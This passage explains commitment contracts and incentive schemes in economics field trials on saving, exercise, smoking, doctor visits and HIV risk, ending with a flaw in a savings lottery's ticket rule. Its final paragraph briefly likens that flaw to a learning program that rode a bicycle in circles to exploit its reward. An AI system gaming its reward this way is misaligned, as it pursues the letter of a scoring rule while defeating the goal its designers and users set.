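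### Paying in advance for a doctor's visit

*Self-Control and Demand for Preventive Health* (Bai, Handel and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of commitment contracts for people with high blood pressure in rural India. Patients could pay in advance for preventive visits to a doctor, and lost the money, 90 to 135 rupees, if they didn't go. About 14 per cent took up the contracts, according to John's review of commitment studies. Only 34 per cent of those who paid went to any of the visits. The contracts had no detectable effect on visits or on health.

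Paying in advance removes the fee from the decision on the day, but not the effort of going. Suppose the trip takes effort worth 60 and the visit brings later benefits worth 100. For a patient who halves later benefits (β = 0.5), going is worth −60 + 50 = −10 even with the visit already paid for, so he stays at home. He also loses the fee, which he would have kept if he had never signed. Bai and colleagues also conclude that many patients were partially sophisticated.

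A pledge had better results at the company gym where Carrera and colleagues later tested payment schedules. Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2015), in *Incentives, Commitments, and Habit Formation in Exercise*, first paid employees to exercise for a few weeks, then let some of them stake their own money on never going 14 days without a visit. Twelve per cent did so, staking $58 on average, and 63 per cent of them kept the pledge. Payments followed by the offer of a pledge increased attendance, and the effect was still detectable several years later, while payments alone had only a modest lasting effect. The paid weeks had shown employees how often they could get to the gym, which may have helped them choose a pledge they could keep.

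The next table shows what happened for every 100 offers of each contract, based on John's figures. For the work contract, each day on which a worker could choose it counts as one offer.

| Contract | Accepted | Followed through | Fell short | Cost of falling short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked savings, first trial | 28 | 14 made another deposit | 14 | Savings stay locked |
| Locked savings, John's trial | 42 | 9 made another deposit | 33 | Savings stay locked |
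| Savings by instalment | 27 | 12 completed the plan | 15 | 150 to 300 pesos |
| Smoking deposit | 11 | 4 passed the test | 7 | 277 pesos on average |
| Prepaid doctor's visits | 14 | 5 went at least once | 9 | 90 to 135 rupees |
| Gym pledge | 12 | 8 kept the pledge | 4 | $58 on average |
| Daily work target | 36 | 35 met the target | 1 | Half a day's pay |

Follow-through is an imperfect measure of benefit, because some of those who succeeded would have done so anyway, and a smoker who cut down but failed the test may still be healthier. But in five of the seven rows, at least as many people fell short as followed through. The exceptions are the gym pledge and the work target, where people had recent experience of the task they were committing to.

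### People who signed up to exercise less

Economists have often treated signing up for a commitment contract as evidence that people know about their own present bias, since people who see no such bias in themselves have no reason to want one. The survey by Ashraf and colleagues supported this interpretation. Women who were more patient about distant choices than about immediate ones were more likely to open the locked account.

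*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer, Stehr, Sydnor and Taubinsky, 2022) tested the assumption directly in an experiment with 1,248 gym members. In one offer, members could choose between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they visited the gym on at least 12 of the next 28 days. Choosing the condition makes sense for someone who wants to exercise more but expects to be lazy. The researchers also offered the reverse, letting people choose to get the $80 only if they went on fewer than 12 days.

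About half of the people who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted one for fewer. Hardly anyone with a self-control problem about exercise should want the second contract, because it pays them to stay at home.

Confusion alone could produce this pattern. Suppose 40 out of 100 people think carefully about each offer and refuse them all, while the other 60 answer more or less at random and accept half of the offers. Thirty people then accept the contract for more visits, and 15 of those also accept the contract for fewer, even though nobody has a self-control problem. Some people may also accept a contract to please the experimenter, or because signing up for a goal feels good.

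The contracts for more visits did increase exercise. But as far as the researchers could measure, the people who accepted them were no more present-biased, and no more aware of their bias, than those who refused. Some members received information that made them more aware of how much they tended to overestimate their future visits. If people took the contracts because they knew their own bias, this should have increased demand, but demand fell. The fall does fit partial sophistication, since people who learn how biased they are may realise that a contract won't keep them to their plan.

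Carrera and co-authors estimate that offering the contracts left people worse off on average, and that paying people for each visit would have produced the same increase in exercise more efficiently.

Neither the savings trials nor the smoking trial included a reverse contract, so we can't tell how many people would have accepted one. A high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge unless other evidence supports it. Kaur and colleagues have such evidence, because the workers who responded most to the approach of payday were also most affected by the contracts. Being idle early in the pay cycle is a sign of present bias that doesn't depend on another answer on a form.

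### Weaker commitments

If people choose penalties badly, a looser commitment may do more good. *Loose Knots* (Karlan and Linden 2014, republished in a journal in 2025) compared two savings schemes for schoolchildren in Uganda, one that restricted the savings to school expenses and one that paid them out in cash that was meant for school. The looser scheme attracted more savings, and when combined with a programme for parents it also raised test scores and spending on school supplies. The strict scheme had no detectable effect.

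A commitment need not involve money. Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices*, offered men in Malawi help with getting an HIV test. An ordinary appointment more than doubled the testing rate, and the effect was concentrated among men who had wanted a commitment. Most of the men who chose to put down a deposit lost it, whereas a man who misses an appointment loses no money. An appointment may also work as a reminder, so commitment may not explain all of its effect.

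Sometimes people who can't save need only a place to put the money, like the tea workers who joined the deferred wage scheme. *Why Don't the Poor Save More?* (2013) reports that simply giving people in Kenya a safe place to keep money raised their savings for health by 66 per cent. Reserving the money for health helped only if people could use it in emergencies, or if friends and relatives often asked them for money.

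Others may run short of money because of what they forget, and a penalty would be a harsh remedy for that. In *Retrieval Failures and Consumption Smoothing*, Augenblick, Jack and colleagues (2026) tested an intervention that changed the beliefs of farming households whose spending drops sharply in the last months of the year. Six weeks later the households had 15 per cent more savings, and they entered the lean months with an extra month's worth. They also invested more in their farms, and their crop revenue the next year was 9 per cent higher.

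A lockbox that protects savings can still do harm, depending on what people buy with the money. Godoy, Karlan and Zinman (2021) found in *Randomization for Causality, Ethnography for Mechanisms* that promoting lockboxes in a largely self-sufficient society increased drinking and raised blood pressure, although nobody had said they were saving for alcohol.

### Rewards that put no savings at risk

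In *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation*, Halpern, French and colleagues (2015) compared deposits and rewards directly by randomly assigning 2,538 people in the United States to different schemes. Some could earn about $800 for giving up smoking. Others had to put down $150 of their own money, which they would get back along with $650 if they quit. A third group got only information and free aids to quitting.

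| | Reward of $800 | Deposit of $150 and reward of $650 | Usual help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the scheme | 90.0% | 13.7% | – |
| Not smoking for six months, everyone assigned | 15.7% | 10.2% | 6.0% |

The reward helped more people because far more of them accepted it. But among the roughly 14 per cent who would have accepted either scheme, the deposit's success rate was 13.2 percentage points higher (interval 3.1 to 22.8).

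Succeeding leaves people $800 better off than failing in both schemes, so a bigger prize can't explain the deposit scheme's advantage. The reward scheme pays $800 for success, while people in the deposit scheme end up either $650 ahead or $150 behind. People seem to have tried harder to avoid losing their own $150 than to win the same amount. A sponsor who offered only the deposit would get this stronger effect from about one person in seven and leave out most of the others who would have quit for a reward.

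Rewards are expensive, though, partly because they also go to people who would have succeeded without them. Out of 100 people in the reward scheme, about 16 quit smoking, including 6 who would have quit anyway. The sponsor pays all 16 of them $800 each, which comes to roughly $1,300 for each of the 10 additional people who quit. The Philippine smoking contract paid smokers nothing beyond their own deposits, but those who failed bore part of the cost.

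Banks can reduce the expense with a lottery, in which savers keep their deposits and have a chance of winning a prize. Gertler, Higgins and colleagues (2023), in *Using Lotteries to Attract Deposits*, tested this across 110 bank branches in Mexico, with prizes that depended on how much people had added to their accounts that month. During the two months of the lottery, the branches opened 40 per cent more accounts and received 21 per cent more deposits. Nearly all the new accounts went to households that had never had a bank account. Deposits and savings remained higher for two to three years, and the branches made more profit. These results don't show whether individual savers completed a plan.

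The Akiba trial in western Kenya (the name means "savings" in Swahili) was designed to test whether rewards for saving could also improve health. Several of its researchers also published Thirumurthy, Bair and colleagues (2026), *Crowding Out Temptation*, an experimental study of savings and health behaviour in Kenya, in October 2026. The trial's protocol, Egbe, Omollo and colleagues (2022), *A savings intervention to reduce men's engagement in HIV risk behaviors*, called for 1,500 men aged 18 to 39 who earned a regular income, drank alcohol or used other substances, and had recently paid for sex with money or gifts. The researchers reasoned that men who save more have less to spend on drink and paid sex, and may also come to think more about the future.

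Half of the men were to get a bank account containing 500 shillings (about $4), help with setting a savings goal, text message reminders and entry to a monthly lottery with prizes from about 500 to 10,000 shillings. The others were to get basic health education and information about saving. The main outcome was new infections with HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases over two years. Egbe and colleagues calculated that the trial could reliably detect a fall of 21 to 25 per cent.

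A man in this scheme risks none of his savings, and he doesn't have to foresee his own weakness to take part. But one group gets the account, the gift, the goal, the reminders and the lottery, so comparing the two groups can't show which of these matters. The lottery also adds to the total reward, so the trial doesn't test a change in timing.

The scheme can also reward a man for withdrawing his savings and depositing them again. AEA RCT Registry's *A savings intervention to reduce men’s engagement in HIV/STI risk behaviors* (2024) gives the example of one ticket for every 100 shillings by which a man's balance rises during the month. Under that rule, a man who deposits 1,000 shillings in January and leaves them there gets 10 tickets. If he withdraws the money in February and puts it back in March, he gets 20. The program that learned to ride its bicycle in circles exploited the same kind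 of flaw. Awarding tickets at the same rate for each month-end balance would give the steady saver 30 tickets by the end of March and the other man 20.
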